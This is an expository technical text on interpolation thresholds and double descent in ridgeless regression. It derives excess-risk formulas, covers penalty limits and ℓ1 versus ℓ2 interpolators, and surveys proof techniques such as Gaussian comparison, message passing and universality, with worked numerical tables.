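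Full rank on average is not enough when the inputs take only a few distinct values. *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression* (Holzmüller, 2020) shows that a sample of n inputs has the largest possible rank with probability one if and only if an input has zero probability of lying in any fixed subspace of dimension min(n, d) − 1. Any distribution with a density satisfies this condition, and the inputs need not be independent.

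With categorical data, linear regression can fail to fit exactly well before n reaches d. Suppose each sample belongs to one of 365 equally likely categories, and each category has its own column, containing 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. No column is a linear combination of the others, so d = 365. Two samples from the same category have identical rows, but their noisy labels almost surely differ, so no linear model can fit both. As in the birthday problem, the chance that at least two samples share a category passes one half at n = 23. With noiseless labels, an exact fit always exists, but it becomes unique only after every category has appeared, which takes about 2,365 samples on average. For these data, the existence and uniqueness thresholds therefore differ by a factor of about 100, and n = d lies between them.

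No model can exactly fit repeated inputs with conflicting labels, however many coefficients it has, because a function gives only one prediction per input. For two such samples, the best prediction is the average of their labels, which leaves a total squared loss of half the squared difference between the labels, or σ² on average. Noiseless repeats don't prevent an exact fit, but they add no new equation.

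### Features count, not raw inputs

A linear model can be linear in p features that are fixed functions of the d raw inputs, such as squares and products. An n × p feature matrix then replaces X, and the rank argument gives a threshold of n = p. The simplest case is adding an intercept, a feature that always equals 1, which raises the threshold from d to d + 1.

With one raw input and the features 1, x, x², …, xᵖ⁻¹, linear regression can fit any p points with different x values exactly, because a polynomial with p coefficients can pass through all of them. If the features are all monomials up to degree m in d raw inputs, the number of features is the binomial coefficient C(m + d, m). Ten raw inputs give thresholds of 11, 66 and 286 for degrees one, two and three. A hundred raw inputs give 101, 5,151 and 176,851.

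Holzmüller proves that the 176,851 features are linearly independent, even though they are computed from only 100 numbers, provided the inputs have a density. With as many samples as features, the feature matrix is square, and its determinant is a function of the raw inputs. For polynomial features this function is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of volume zero. So if one set of inputs gives a non-zero determinant, almost every set does.

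If some of the p features are linear combinations of others, the limit is the number of linearly independent features rather than p. For example, a thousand random linear combinations of ten raw inputs still allow exact fits only up to n = 10. Squaring each combination raises the limit to 55, the number of distinct squares and pairwise products of ten inputs.

More strongly nonlinear features remove this cap. A random-features model is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random weights, so training adjusts only the p weights of the last layer. Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, trained such models to tell frogs from trucks in 100 images with 3,072 pixel values each. The training error reached zero once p was at least 100. A model with 50 features could not fit the labels, even though each image had far more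 pixel values than there were images. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) places the peak in test error near the same point, p = n.

Holzmüller also covers deeper random networks. If the activation function is analytic and not a polynomial, as with the sigmoid or tanh, and the random weights have a density, the feature matrix has full rank almost surely. The inputs do not need a density and could all lie on one curve, as long as no single value has positive probability.

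The theorem does not extend to ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and is the activation that Iurada and colleagues used. If all the weights and inputs are positive, a ReLU layer is linear, and its rank cannot exceed the number of raw inputs. The probability of this is not zero, but it is extremely small when there are many random weights of either sign, which is consistent with the experimental result.

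### Kernels without a finite threshold

Kernel regression works with similarities between inputs instead of a list of features. The kernel k(x, x′) is the inner product of two inputs' feature vectors, and the kernel matrix K contains its value for every pair of training samples. Kernel regression can fit every label vector exactly if and only if K is invertible. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that the minimum-norm kernel fit reproduces any labels when K is strictly positive definite and fails on some labels when K is singular.

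K is the feature matrix times its transpose, so the rank of K cannot exceed p. The polynomial kernel (xᵀx′ + c)ᵐ with c > 0 corresponds to the C(m + d, m) polynomial features above, so it has the same finite threshold. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) calls a kernel strictly positive definite if K is strictly positive definite for every set of distinct inputs. Such a kernel can fit any labels at any sample size, so p cannot be finite. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2) is an example.

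For these kernels, the threshold is infinite in both senses. If the inputs are distinct, an exact fit to noisy labels exists at every n. Noiseless labels always have more than one exact fit, because infinitely many directions in feature space remain free. The minimum-norm interpolator is still unique at every n.

An exact fit may still need a very large norm. For two samples with labels 1 and −1 under the Gaussian kernel, the minimum-norm interpolator has a norm of about 2.3 if the inputs are 1 apart and about 200 if they are 0.01 apart. With a penalty of λ = 0.01, the predictions for the closer pair would be only about 0.005 and −0.005. The absence of a threshold therefore applies to the limit λ → 0+, and a small fixed penalty can leave large training errors on nearby inputs with different labels.

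### Early reports of a peak at n = d

Researchers noticed this threshold's effect on prediction long before the threshold had its present name. In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) trace the observation to Vallet and colleagues, who in 1989 trained classifiers by minimum-norm linear regression on artificial data. As the sample grew, the test error fell, rose to a peak and fell again. In 1990, Opper and colleagues derived the effect theoretically for particular settings with very many inputs, where predictions improve as soon as n/d moves away from 1 in either direction.

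In 1998, Skurichina and Duin found that adding purely random features could improve a classifier when n = d. The rank argument helps explain this, since extra columns raise the number of coefficients and move the threshold away from the sample size. Duin reported similar curves on real data in 2000, this time varying the number of features. The term "double descent" dates from a 2019 paper by Belkin and colleagues, which also showed the pattern in two-layer neural networks and random forests. Loog and colleagues wrote their letter in response to correct the impression that earlier researchers had overlooked the pattern.

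## What happens to the test error near the threshold as the penalty vanishes?

With noisy labels, the excess risk of ridgeless regression rises steeply as n approaches d from either side. If the labels are noiseless, it falls steadily as n increases and reaches zero at n = d. The peak occurs because the smallest singular values of X amplify errors in the labels, and a modest fixed penalty flattens it.

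### The excess risk for Gaussian inputs

Let the entries of X be independent standard Gaussian variables, so that the excess risk is ‖β̂ − β⋆‖². If n < d, substituting y = Xβ⋆ + ε into the minimum-norm interpolator gives

β̂ − β⋆ = −(I − P)β⋆ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε

where P is the projection onto the row space of X. The vector (I − P)β⋆ is the part of the true coefficients in the null space, which the fit misses entirely. The noise vector lies in the row space. The two vectors are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add.

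The row space of a Gaussian matrix is a uniformly random n-dimensional subspace. On average it captures a fraction n/d of the squared length of any fixed vector, so the missed signal averages (1 − n/d)‖β⋆‖².

For a given X, the squared length of the noise vector averages σ² Σ 1/s², as before. The sum Σ 1/s² also equals Σ 1/D², with one term per row, where D is the distance from the row to the span of the other n − 1 rows. Those rows leave d − n + 1 perpendicular directions free, so D² is a sum of d − n + 1 squared standard Gaussian variables. The reciprocal of a sum of k such squares has mean 1/(k − 2) if k > 2 and an infinite mean otherwise. Each of the n rows therefore contributes 1/(d − n − 1) on average, and the expected excess risk is

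(1 − n/d)‖β⋆‖² + σ² n/(d − n − 1) for n ≤ d − 2.

If n > d, the null space is empty and the fit misses no signal. The same argument applied to the d columns of X gives

σ² d/(n − d − 1) for n ≥ d + 2.

When n is d − 1, d or d + 1 and the labels are noisy, the expected excess risk is infinite. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, prove these formulas for every finite n and d, and credit the n > d case to work by Breiman and Freedman in 1983. (Their risk includes the noise in the new label, which adds σ².)

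In the high-dimensional limit, the −1 in each denominator becomes negligible. Hastie and colleagues prove the limiting formulas for inputs that are independent and identically distributed with mean zero, variance one and a finite moment of order slightly above four, so the inputs need not be Gaussian.

### A worked example

The table uses d = 1,000 and ‖β⋆‖² = 1. Predicting zero for every input would have an excess risk of 1.

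| n | Missed signal | Amplified noise, σ² = 0.25 | Excess risk, σ² = 0.25 | Excess risk, σ² = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 2.27 | 2.37 | 0.10 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 0.01 |
| 1,010 | 0 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 0 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

With noisy labels, the excess risk of the ridgeless fit shows double descent as the number of samples n grows. It falls to a low point at about n = 500, rises to a peak, and doesn't drop below that low point until about n = 1,335. Between roughly 750 and 1,250 samples, the fit does worse than always predicting zero.

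Hastie and colleagues derive these turning points in general. If σ < ‖β⋆‖, the test error has a low point at n/d = 1 − σ/‖β⋆‖. If σ ≥ ‖β⋆‖, there is no such low point, and the fit is worse than predicting zero for every n < d.

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, simulated the same setting with d = 1,000 and σ = 0.1. The error averaged over 50 trials closely followed the formulas and peaked at n = d. Nakkiran splits the error into bias and variance differently from Hastie and colleagues, who hold X fixed and count all of the missed signal as bias. Nakkiran also averages over X. Because the missed directions change from sample to sample, only (1 − n/d)²‖β⋆‖² then counts as bias, and the rest counts as variance. At n = 500 this moves 0.25 from bias to variance without changing the total.

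With σ² = 0, the threshold is still at n = 1,000, where the exact fit becomes unique, but the excess risk has no peak there because the labels contain no errors for the small singular values to amplify. Any positive noise variance produces a peak, although it may be narrow. With σ² = 0.0001, the excess risk is 0.02 at n = 990 and 0.10 at n = 998.

### Why another sample can make predictions worse

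Near the threshold, a new sample lies mostly in directions that the existing samples already span. Nakkiran illustrates this with d − 1 perpendicular rows of length d, whose singular values all equal d. A new Gaussian row has d components of typical size 1, and only one lies outside the span of the existing rows. Adding this row creates a singular value below about 0.7. For d = 1,000, the smallest singular value therefore drops from 1,000 to less than 1, and the fit divides the noise in the corresponding direction by this value.

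The formulas give the effect of adding a single sample in the worked example. The 501st and 991st samples each reduce the missed signal by 0.001. The 501st increases the amplified noise by about 0.001, so the excess risk barely changes, but the 991st increases the amplified noise by about 3.5.

Near the threshold, even the smallest exact fit is large, so choosing it does little to limit the test error. At n = 990 the squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolator averages about 28.5, compared with 1 for the true coefficients. Hastie and colleagues use the norm to explain why the error can fall again as a model grows. With n fixed, adding columns spreads the fit to the same labels over more coefficients, so the smallest norm generally decreases.

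### How small the penalty must be

With a ridge penalty, the noise contributes σ²s²/(s² + λ)² along a direction with singular value s, instead of σ²/s².

For Gaussian inputs, the smallest squared singular value is near (√d − √n)², or about 0.025 at n = 990. The corresponding singular direction contributes about 10 to the excess risk of the ridgeless fit, but only about 0.006 with λ = 1. The penalty also shrinks the signal along this direction, but this adds little error because the squared component of β⋆ there averages only 0.001.

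| n | Smallest s², approximately | λ → 0+ | λ = 1 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 900 | 2.6 | 2.37 | 2.00 | 0.48 |
| 990 | 0.025 | 27.5 | 3.8 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | infinite | 3.8 | 0.44 |
| 1,010 | 0.025 | 27.8 | 3.8 | 0.44 |
| 1,100 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.41 |
| 2,000 | 172 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The last three columns give the excess risk for σ² = 0.25. The values for positive λ come from the limiting ridge formula of Hastie and colleagues, and those for λ → 0+ come from the exact finite-size formula. At n = 990 the limiting formula gives 24.8 for the ridgeless fit, so finite size still matters there. A penalty of 1 leaves a much lower peak, and a penalty of 100, only a tenth of the average squared singular value at n = 1,000, removes it. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* also includes experiments on synthetic and real data in which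 a small ridge penalty removes the peak.

To observe the ridgeless peak, an experimenter therefore has to make λ much smaller near the threshold than elsewhere. By the bound based on the smallest singular value, λ must be at most about 0.87 at n = 500, 0.027 at n = 900 and 0.00025 at n = 990 for the ridge solution to be within 1% of its limit. If a test error curve has no peak, λ may simply have been too large.

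### Which limit comes first

Most exact results let n and d grow and also let the penalty vanish. Away from the threshold, the order of these two limits does not affect the answer. If n/d stays fixed at any value other than 1, the smallest non-zero squared singular value grows in proportion to n, so a small enough λ/n is negligible at every size. Hastie and colleagues use this to exchange the two limits. Their proof bounds how fast the missed signal can change with λ/n, and this bound diverges as d/n approaches 1.

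At n = d, suppose n and d go to infinity first, with λ/n held fixed. For small λ/n, the excess risk is then about

(σ²/2)√(n/λ)

which grows without bound as λ/n → 0. *Double Descent in Quantum Kernel Ridge Regression* (2026) derives the same inverse square root for kernels built from quantum states, and finds that the corresponding factor stays finite on both sides of the threshold.

If λ goes to zero with n and d fixed, the excess risk for a given data set stops growing, because X is almost surely invertible and the ridgeless error is finite. *Triple descent in quantum linear regression* (2026) warns that its threshold formula holds only if the dimension goes to infinity before the penalty goes to zero. In the Gaussian case, the smallest squared singular value at n = d is typically of order 1/d. For d = 1,000, the error of a typical data set therefore levels off once λ is well below 0.001,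 while the square-root formula keeps rising.

The phrase "small fixed penalty" is also ambiguous at the threshold, because the penalty can be fixed in total or per sample. With σ² = 0.25 and λ = 1, the excess risk at n = d is about 3.8 for d = 1,000 but 12.4 for d = 10,000. Raising λ to 10 in the larger problem, which gives both problems the same λ/n, brings the risk back to 3.8. A fixed penalty keeps the peak bounded at all sizes only if it is fixed per sample.

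### Average and typical error

An infinite expected risk at n = d does not make the error infinite for any particular data set. It means that very large errors are common enough to dominate the average. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, show that for fixed n and d, the probability of an excess risk above x falls only like

x^(−(|d − n| + 1)/2)

for large x. The cause is the distance D from the derivation above. The probability that one row lies within a small distance t of the span of the others is proportional to t^(d − n + 1), and such a row contributes 1/t² to the amplification. Above the threshold, the same holds for columns.

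At n = d the exponent is 1/2, so an error 100 times larger is only 10 times rarer. When n and d differ by 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. At n = 990 in the worked example, the exponent is 5.5 and extreme draws are much rarer. A positive λ removes this tail because it caps the contribution of every direction. Zhu and Lu prove a lower bound of the same kind for every linear method that fits the data exactly, so choosing a different linear interpolator does not remove the tail.

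Farther from the threshold, the error hardly varies between data sets. Li, Xie and Wang (2020), in *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator*, derive its fluctuations after averaging over the label noise. In the worked example, their formula gives the error a standard deviation of about 0.04 around 2.5 at n = 1,100, and about 0.0005 around 0.25 at n = 2,000. They also plot 95% confidence bands for d = 100. For some pairs of sample sizes below 100, the whole band for the larger sample lies above the band for the smaller one, so chance does not explain the increase in error.

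### Correlated inputs and random features

Above the threshold, correlations among the inputs make no difference to the limiting excess risk, which remains σ²d/(n − d) for any well-behaved invertible covariance Σ. Below it, the excess risk depends on the eigenvalues ν₁, …, ν_d of Σ and on the direction of β⋆. Hastie and colleagues express both the missed signal and the amplified noise through a single number, which is equivalent to the positive solution τ of

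Σᵢ νᵢ/(νᵢ + τ) = n.

For uncorrelated inputs with variance one, τ = d/n − 1. In general, τ falls to zero as n approaches d and the amplified noise grows without bound, so the test error still peaks at the threshold.

If every pair of inputs has correlation ρ and β⋆ points in a random direction, the missed signal is multiplied by 1 − ρ, while the amplified noise stays the same. With ρ = 0.5, the excess risk at n = 500 in the worked example would be 0.50 instead of 0.75.

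A stronger effect appears when the inputs are noisy measurements of a few hidden factors that also determine the label, because each extra input helps to average out the measurement noise. Hastie and colleagues find that, in natural settings of this model, the error falls steadily as d grows beyond n and is lowest when d is far larger than n. If the inputs are instead uncorrelated and include everything relevant, the error approaches that of predicting zero when d/n is very large. Whether a zero penalty can be optimal depends partly on which of these cases a real data set resembles.

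The formulas for correlated inputs have finite-size error bounds of order n^(−1/7), provided d/n stays away from 1. The proof uses the vanishing-regularisation limit by replacing the ridgeless solution with a ridge solution whose penalty per sample is n^(−1/7) and showing that the difference is small.

Hastie and colleagues also consider random-features models with p nonlinear features of Gaussian raw inputs. These features are heavily dependent, since a few of them can determine the rest. But if the activation function has no linear component (a shifted absolute value, for example), the limiting excess risk is the same as for p independent inputs. In simulations with n = 200, the risk depended on p/n but not on the number of raw inputs, which ranged from 100 to 400. For activations with a linear component, the amplified noise matches that of a linear model with correlated inputs. These theorems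 take n and p to infinity before taking λ to zero.

### Missing inputs act as noise

If the regression omits relevant inputs, the peak can return even with noiseless labels. When the omitted inputs have true coefficients θ and all inputs are independent with variance one, Hastie and colleagues show that the fit behaves as though the noise variance were σ² + ‖θ‖². The omitted part also adds ‖θ‖² to the excess risk, since the model cannot predict it. With ‖θ‖² = 0.25 and no label noise, the excess risk at n = 990 would be about 27.8.

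If the omitted inputs are correlated with the included ones, and all are Gaussian, the regression can recover the part of the omitted inputs' effect that the included inputs predict. That part changes the coefficients, and only the remainder acts as noise.

Misspecification also explains how a larger model can predict better than any model below the threshold. Take 40 samples with noiseless labels that depend on 100 inputs, with ‖β⋆‖² = 1, and fit d of those inputs chosen at random. The formula of Belkin and colleagues gives the following average excess risks:

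| Inputs used, d | 0 | 38 | 42 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess risk | 1 | 24.2 | 23.8 | 0.60 |

Using more inputs reduces the unmodelled part and moves the model away from the threshold. This result depends on choosing inputs at random. If an analyst knew which inputs mattered most and added them in that order, the best model could have fewer coefficients than samples, as Belkin and colleagues show in an example where the coefficients decline quickly.

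### The distribution of the ridgeless solution

In *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*, Han and Xu (2026) describe the whole vector of coefficient errors, not only the excess risk, when d/n is above 1 by some fixed margin. They prove that β̂ behaves like a ridge estimate in a simpler problem, where one observes Σ^(1/2)β⋆ directly with independent Gaussian noise in each coordinate. The penalty in this simpler problem is τ, defined above, which is positive even though the original penalty is zero. The noise has variance (σ² + R)/n, where R is the excess risk of the ridgeless fit.

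For uncorrelated inputs with variance one, this becomes

β̂ ≈ (n/d)(β⋆ + noise)

so the fit shrinks every coefficient by the factor n/d after adding noise to it. The excess risk must then satisfy

R = (1 − n/d)²‖β⋆‖² + (n/d)(σ² + R)

and solving for R gives the limiting formula again. In the worked example, a true coefficient has a typical size of 0.03. At n = 500, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.045 and the fit halves the sum. At n = 990 the noise is about 0.16, five times the size of a typical coefficient, and the fit shrinks the sum by only 1%.

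This description also covers other measures of error, such as the average absolute error of the coefficients. For Gaussian inputs, the distribution result holds for every β⋆ of bounded length. For more general inputs, Han and Xu prove it for most directions of β⋆. The result holds uniformly for all penalties down to zero, but only while d/n is bounded away from 1. Closer to the threshold, or with more samples than coefficients, their theorems require λ/d to exceed a positive constant.

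With a positive penalty λ, τ solves the same equation with n replaced by n − λ/τ, so a small λ matters much more near the threshold, where τ is small. In the worked example, λ = 1 raises τ from 1 to only 1.004 at n = 500, but at n = 990 it nearly quadruples τ, from 0.010 to 0.038.

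## How is the limit computed for penalties other than ridge?

For most norms, the minimum-norm interpolator has no formula, but its excess risk can still be calculated in high dimensions. Han and Xu's description of the ridgeless fit also applies to other penalties. Each estimated coefficient behaves like the true coefficient plus Gaussian noise, passed through a shrinkage rule. The norm determines the shape of the rule, and two equations determine the noise level and the amount of shrinkage.

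### The shrinkage rule

Kur and colleagues derive the equations for the ℓr norms, (Σ|βⱼ|ʳ)^(1/r), which include ℓ1 and ℓ2. They give the Gaussian inputs variance 1/n instead of 1. This only changes the units, because dividing every input by √n and multiplying every coefficient by √n leaves all predictions the same. Conveniently, a typical coefficient then keeps a fixed size as n and d grow. In these units the excess risk is d/n times the average squared error per coefficient.

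Let B be a true coefficient picked at random from the entries of β⋆, let G be a standard Gaussian variable, and let τ be the effective noise level. The shrinkage rule receives B + τG, or z = B/τ + G when measured in units of the noise. The rule is the proximal operator of the penalty:

η(z) = the value of u that minimises ½(u − z)² + (α/r)|u|ʳ

The coefficient estimate is τη(z), and α sets the amount of shrinkage. (Han and Xu's effective penalty, earlier written τ, corresponds to α here.) For r = 2, the rule is z/(1 + α), which reduces every input by the same factor. For r = 1, it is soft thresholding, which moves z towards zero by α, or to zero if |z| ≤ α. With α = 1, the inputs 0.5, 1.5 and 4 become 0.25, 0.75 and 2 under the ℓ2 rule, but 0, 0.5 and 3 under soft thresholding.

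### The two equations

The first equation determines the noise level:

τ² = σ² + (d/n) E[(τη(B/τ + G) − B)²]

The last term is the excess risk, so τ² is the mean squared error when predicting a new noisy label. This term appears because the data about any one coefficient are mixed with the label noise and with the errors in all the other coefficients. Each of those errors is multiplied by an unrelated random input, and the sum of these many small terms is nearly Gaussian. The estimation error therefore adds to the noise that causes it, and τ is the noise level at which the two sides of the equation are equal.

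The second equation involves the average slope of the rule, D = E[η′(B/τ + G)]. Kur and colleagues use the square-root loss, and prove that the root-mean-square training residual tends to

τ(1 − (d/n)D)

if this number is positive. The residual is smaller than τ, the typical error on a new label, because the fit has already adapted to the training labels. The product dD measures how many degrees of freedom it has used. Soft thresholding has slope 1 where its output is non-zero and slope 0 elsewhere, so for the ℓ1 norm dD is the number of non-zero coefficients.

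While the training error is positive, λ determines α. For the ℓ1 norm the relation is simply α = λ, where λ is the penalty strength for inputs of variance one. For r > 1 it also involves the average size of the shrunken coefficients. An interpolator has no training error, so for n < d the second equation becomes

D = n/d

and λ drops out. The fit uses n degrees of freedom to match n labels.

These results assume that the equations have a solution with τ > 0. Kur and colleagues prove that there is at most one such solution, and that it exists when the labels are noisy and 1 < r < 2. When the labels are noiseless and the interpolator equals β⋆, τ is zero. Finding the smallest sample size at which this happens requires a separate calculation.

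### The ridge case

For the ℓ2 norm the equations can be solved by hand. Let a = n/d. The slope of the rule is 1/(1 + α) everywhere, so the second equation gives α = d/n − 1 and the estimate is a(B + τG), as Han and Xu found. The first equation is then their equation for the excess risk in different units, and solving it gives an average squared error per coefficient of

e = a²σ²/(1 − a) + (1 − a)E[B²]

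Dividing by a and returning to inputs of variance one gives the limiting ridgeless risk again, with ‖β⋆‖² equal to E[B²]/a. In the worked example with n = 500, d = 1,000, σ² = 0.25 and ‖β⋆‖² = 1, E[B²] is 0.5 and e is 0.375, so the excess risk is 0.75 and τ² is 1.

### The ℓ1 case

With soft thresholding, the equations usually have to be solved numerically, but there are still only two equations in two unknowns. Solving them for the same n, d and σ² gives the following excess risks.

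| True coefficients | ℓ2 interpolator | ℓ1 interpolator |
|---|---|---|
| All zero | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 Gaussian values, ‖β⋆‖² = 1 | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| 50 non-zero values of equal size, ‖β⋆‖² = 1 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

The ℓ1 risk depends on the whole distribution of the coefficients, while the ℓ2 risk depends on β⋆ only through its length, because the ℓ2 rule treats all inputs alike. In the last row, α is about 0.72 and τ about 0.87. The ℓ1 interpolator keeps nearly all of the 50 real coefficients, but it must have about 500 non-zero coefficients in total to fit the noise, so about 450 are spurious. The same α is the critical penalty strength for the square-root loss, so for every λ below about 0.72 the penalised solution is already the exact fit.

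Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, give a similar pair of equations for any separable convex penalty, meaning a sum of convex functions of the individual coefficients. They allow the inputs to have unequal variances, and they use the equations to find a lower bound on the error of every interpolator in this class. When the inputs have equal variance and the true coefficients are Gaussian, the bound is tight and ℓ2 is the best choice. In that case every rule with average slope n/d has the same covariance with the true coefficients, and a straight line has the smallest variance of these rules. This is why ℓ1 does worse than ℓ2 in the second row of the table. For sparse coefficients, a curved rule can do better than a straight line.

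### The two branches of the limit

With squared loss, the limit λ → 0+ works differently on the two sides of the threshold. For ridge regression, the penalty strength and the shrinkage satisfy

λ/n = αc, where c = 1 − (d/n)D

As λ vanishes, either α or c must therefore vanish. The factor c measures the loss's curvature at its minimum when one coefficient moves slightly and the others readjust to keep the loss as low as possible. If n > d and there is no penalty, the other coefficients cannot fully compensate, and c is 1 − d/n. If n < d, they can, so the loss has a flat direction and c is zero.

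The table shows both quantities for d = 1,000.

| λ | α at n = 500 | c at n = 500 | α at n = 2,000 | c at n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.35 | 0.148 | 0.092 | 0.542 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 0.019 | 0.0099 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 1.004 | 0.002 | 0.0010 | 0.5005 |
| → 0+ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

At n = 500 the curvature vanishes but the shrinkage does not, so the penalty still affects the limiting solution even though its strength goes to zero. At n = 2,000 the shrinkage vanishes and the limit is ordinary least squares. The first equation then gives τ² = σ²n/(n − d), and the mean squared training residual is τ²c² = σ²(1 − d/n), which matches the average loss of (n − d)σ² from the rank argument. The same is true of the lasso, whose optimality conditions give λ = 2√n·ταc, so either the shrinkage or the curvature must vanish as λ goes to zero.

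Erba and colleagues turn this into a rule for computing the limit. Below the threshold, they first divide the objective by λ, which does not change its minimiser:

(training loss)/λ + penalty

As λ → 0+, the loss becomes a constraint that the fit be exact, leaving only the penalty to minimise. Above the threshold with noisy labels, this rescaled problem has no finite solution because no exact fit exists, so the limit is instead computed by setting λ = 0 in the original equations. With noiseless labels, an exact fit always exists, and the rescaled equations work at every sample size.

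When a model's threshold is unknown, the curvature shows which branch applies. Erba and colleagues solve the equations with λ = 0 at large sample sizes, where the minimiser is unique, and then reduce the sample size until the curvature reaches zero, which happens at the interpolation threshold.

Martin and colleagues find the same two branches by analysing the training dynamics of quadratic networks. In these networks, the shrinkage rule acts on the eigenvalues of the matrix that determines the predictions. When the network is wide enough, the fitted matrix behaves like the true matrix plus a Gaussian random matrix, with every eigenvalue of this sum reduced by a constant q and any negative results set to zero. As λ → 0+ below the threshold, q stays positive and λ/q, their measure of curvature, goes to zero. Above the threshold, q goes to zero and λ/q stays positive.

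### Gaussian comparison

The proof in Kur and colleagues uses the convex Gaussian min-max theorem. Introducing a multiplier for each of the n equations in Xβ = y turns the minimum-norm problem for a penalty Ω into

minimise over β, maximise over u: Ω(β) + uᵀ(Xβ − y)

The theorem compares this problem with an auxiliary one that replaces the n × d Gaussian matrix with two Gaussian vectors, g of length n and h of length d. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) credits it to Gordon's work in 1985 and to Thrampoulidis and colleagues in 2015. The theorem shows that the original minimum is unlikely to fall below the auxiliary one. If the problem is convex, the original minimum is also unlikely to be higher, so if the auxiliary minimum concentrates around one value, the original does too.

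The auxiliary problem is much simpler because its n equations collapse into one constraint. For large n, and with inputs of variance 1/n, it is approximately

minimise Ω(β) subject to hᵀ(β − β⋆) ≥ nτ, where τ² = σ² + ‖β − β⋆‖²/n

Both fixed-point equations follow from this, and the first is the definition of τ. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero shows that each coefficient is a shrunken version of β⋆ⱼ + τhⱼ, so the Gaussian noise comes from h. Integration by parts then gives hᵀ(β − β⋆) ≈ τdD. Because the constraint holds with equality at the minimum, we can equate this to nτ, which gives the second equation, D = n/d.

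A proof must also carry information about the minimiser, not only the minimum value, back to the original problem. Kur and colleagues do this by proving that the auxiliary minimisers are stable, so fits far from the predicted one have a clearly higher objective. For interpolators, they first use the fact that, with the square-root loss, a small enough positive penalty already gives the exact fit. Varma and Hassibi use the same comparison theorem but assume that the true coefficients are independent draws from one distribution, which Kur and colleagues do not require.

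The fixed-point equations require n/d to stay constant, so they do not apply when d grows much faster than n. This happens in the sparse problem where prediction error jumps from zero to the error of always predicting zero. For that problem, Kur and colleagues control the objective near particular points instead of solving for the minimiser. They use Gaussian comparison to control it around β⋆ on one side of the jump, and other Gaussian estimates to control it around zero on the other.

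### Message passing and the replica method

Approximate message passing reaches the same equations through an algorithm. For penalised linear regression, with inputs of variance 1/n, it repeats two steps:

z_t = y − Xβ_t + (d/n)D_t z_{t−1}

β_{t+1} = τ_t η((β_t + Xᵀz_t)/τ_t)

D_t is the average slope in the step that produced β_t. Without the last term in the first line, this would be ordinary gradient descent with shrinkage. That term removes the dependence between the current estimate and the data matrix, so that β_t + Xᵀz_t behaves like β⋆ plus fresh Gaussian noise at every step. The noise level follows a recursion called state evolution, in which τ²_{t+1} equals the right-hand side of the first fixed-point equation evaluated at τ_t. In the ridge example at n = 500, with α held at 1, the recursion is τ²_{t+1} = 0.5 + τ²_t/2, so the distance between τ²_t and its limit of 1 halves at each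 step.

At a fixed point, the first line becomes y − Xβ = (1 − (d/n)D)z. The entries of z have typical size τ, so this gives the formula for the training residual.

Erba and colleagues base their proof for quadratic networks on a matrix version of this algorithm. The algorithm's fixed points solve the convex training problem, and state evolution gives their errors exactly in the high-dimensional limit. To guarantee convergence, they add a small squared penalty on the matrix, which makes the problem strongly convex, and remove it at the end. The theorem covers λ > 0. Above the threshold, they describe its use at λ = 0 as valid at least heuristically. Below the threshold, they take the limit λ → 0 in the equations, not in the training problem. By contrast, the interpolator result of Kur and colleagues applies directly to the exact fit.

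The replica method, which comes from statistical physics, calculates the minimum from the average logarithm of an integral over all possible fits. That average is hard to compute, so the method instead averages whole-number powers of the integral, which amounts to studying several copies of the system, and extrapolates to a power of zero. Nothing guarantees that the extrapolation is valid, so the method is not a proof. Erba and colleagues note that it gives the same formula they prove through message passing, so its answer is right in this case.

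Like the replica method, the analysis by Martin and colleagues is not rigorous, because it relies on unproved simplifications of the dynamics. It agrees with the equations of Erba and colleagues for networks at least as wide as the number of inputs. For narrower networks, where the equations can depend on the width, the evidence for it comes from simulations.

### Beyond Gaussian inputs

All of these derivations assume Gaussian data. Gaussian universality is the claim that other data with the same means and covariances give the same results. *Universality of regularized regression estimators in high dimensions* (2022) proves this for regularised regression when the entries of X are independent. The paper also gives a counterexample in which the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance but are not independent. Its simulations confirm that the ridge and lasso risks then differ from the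 Gaussian prediction.

For example, if each row of X has Gaussian inputs of variance one and is multiplied by √0.2 or √1.8 with equal probability, the inputs are still uncorrelated and their average variance is still one. But fitting a row multiplied by s is equivalent to fitting the original row with its noise divided by s. For n < d, the amplified noise in the ridgeless fit grows by a factor of about 2.8, the average of 1/s². In the worked example, this raises the excess risk at n = 500 from 0.75 to about 1.19. The threshold stays at n = d.

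*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) separates three claims that are often called Gaussian universality: that the prediction error matches the Gaussian case, that predictions on new inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, and that the fitted coefficients do. The first is the weakest for present purposes. With squared loss, it can hold even when predictions are not Gaussian, so non-Gaussian predictions do not by themselves invalidate a risk formula.

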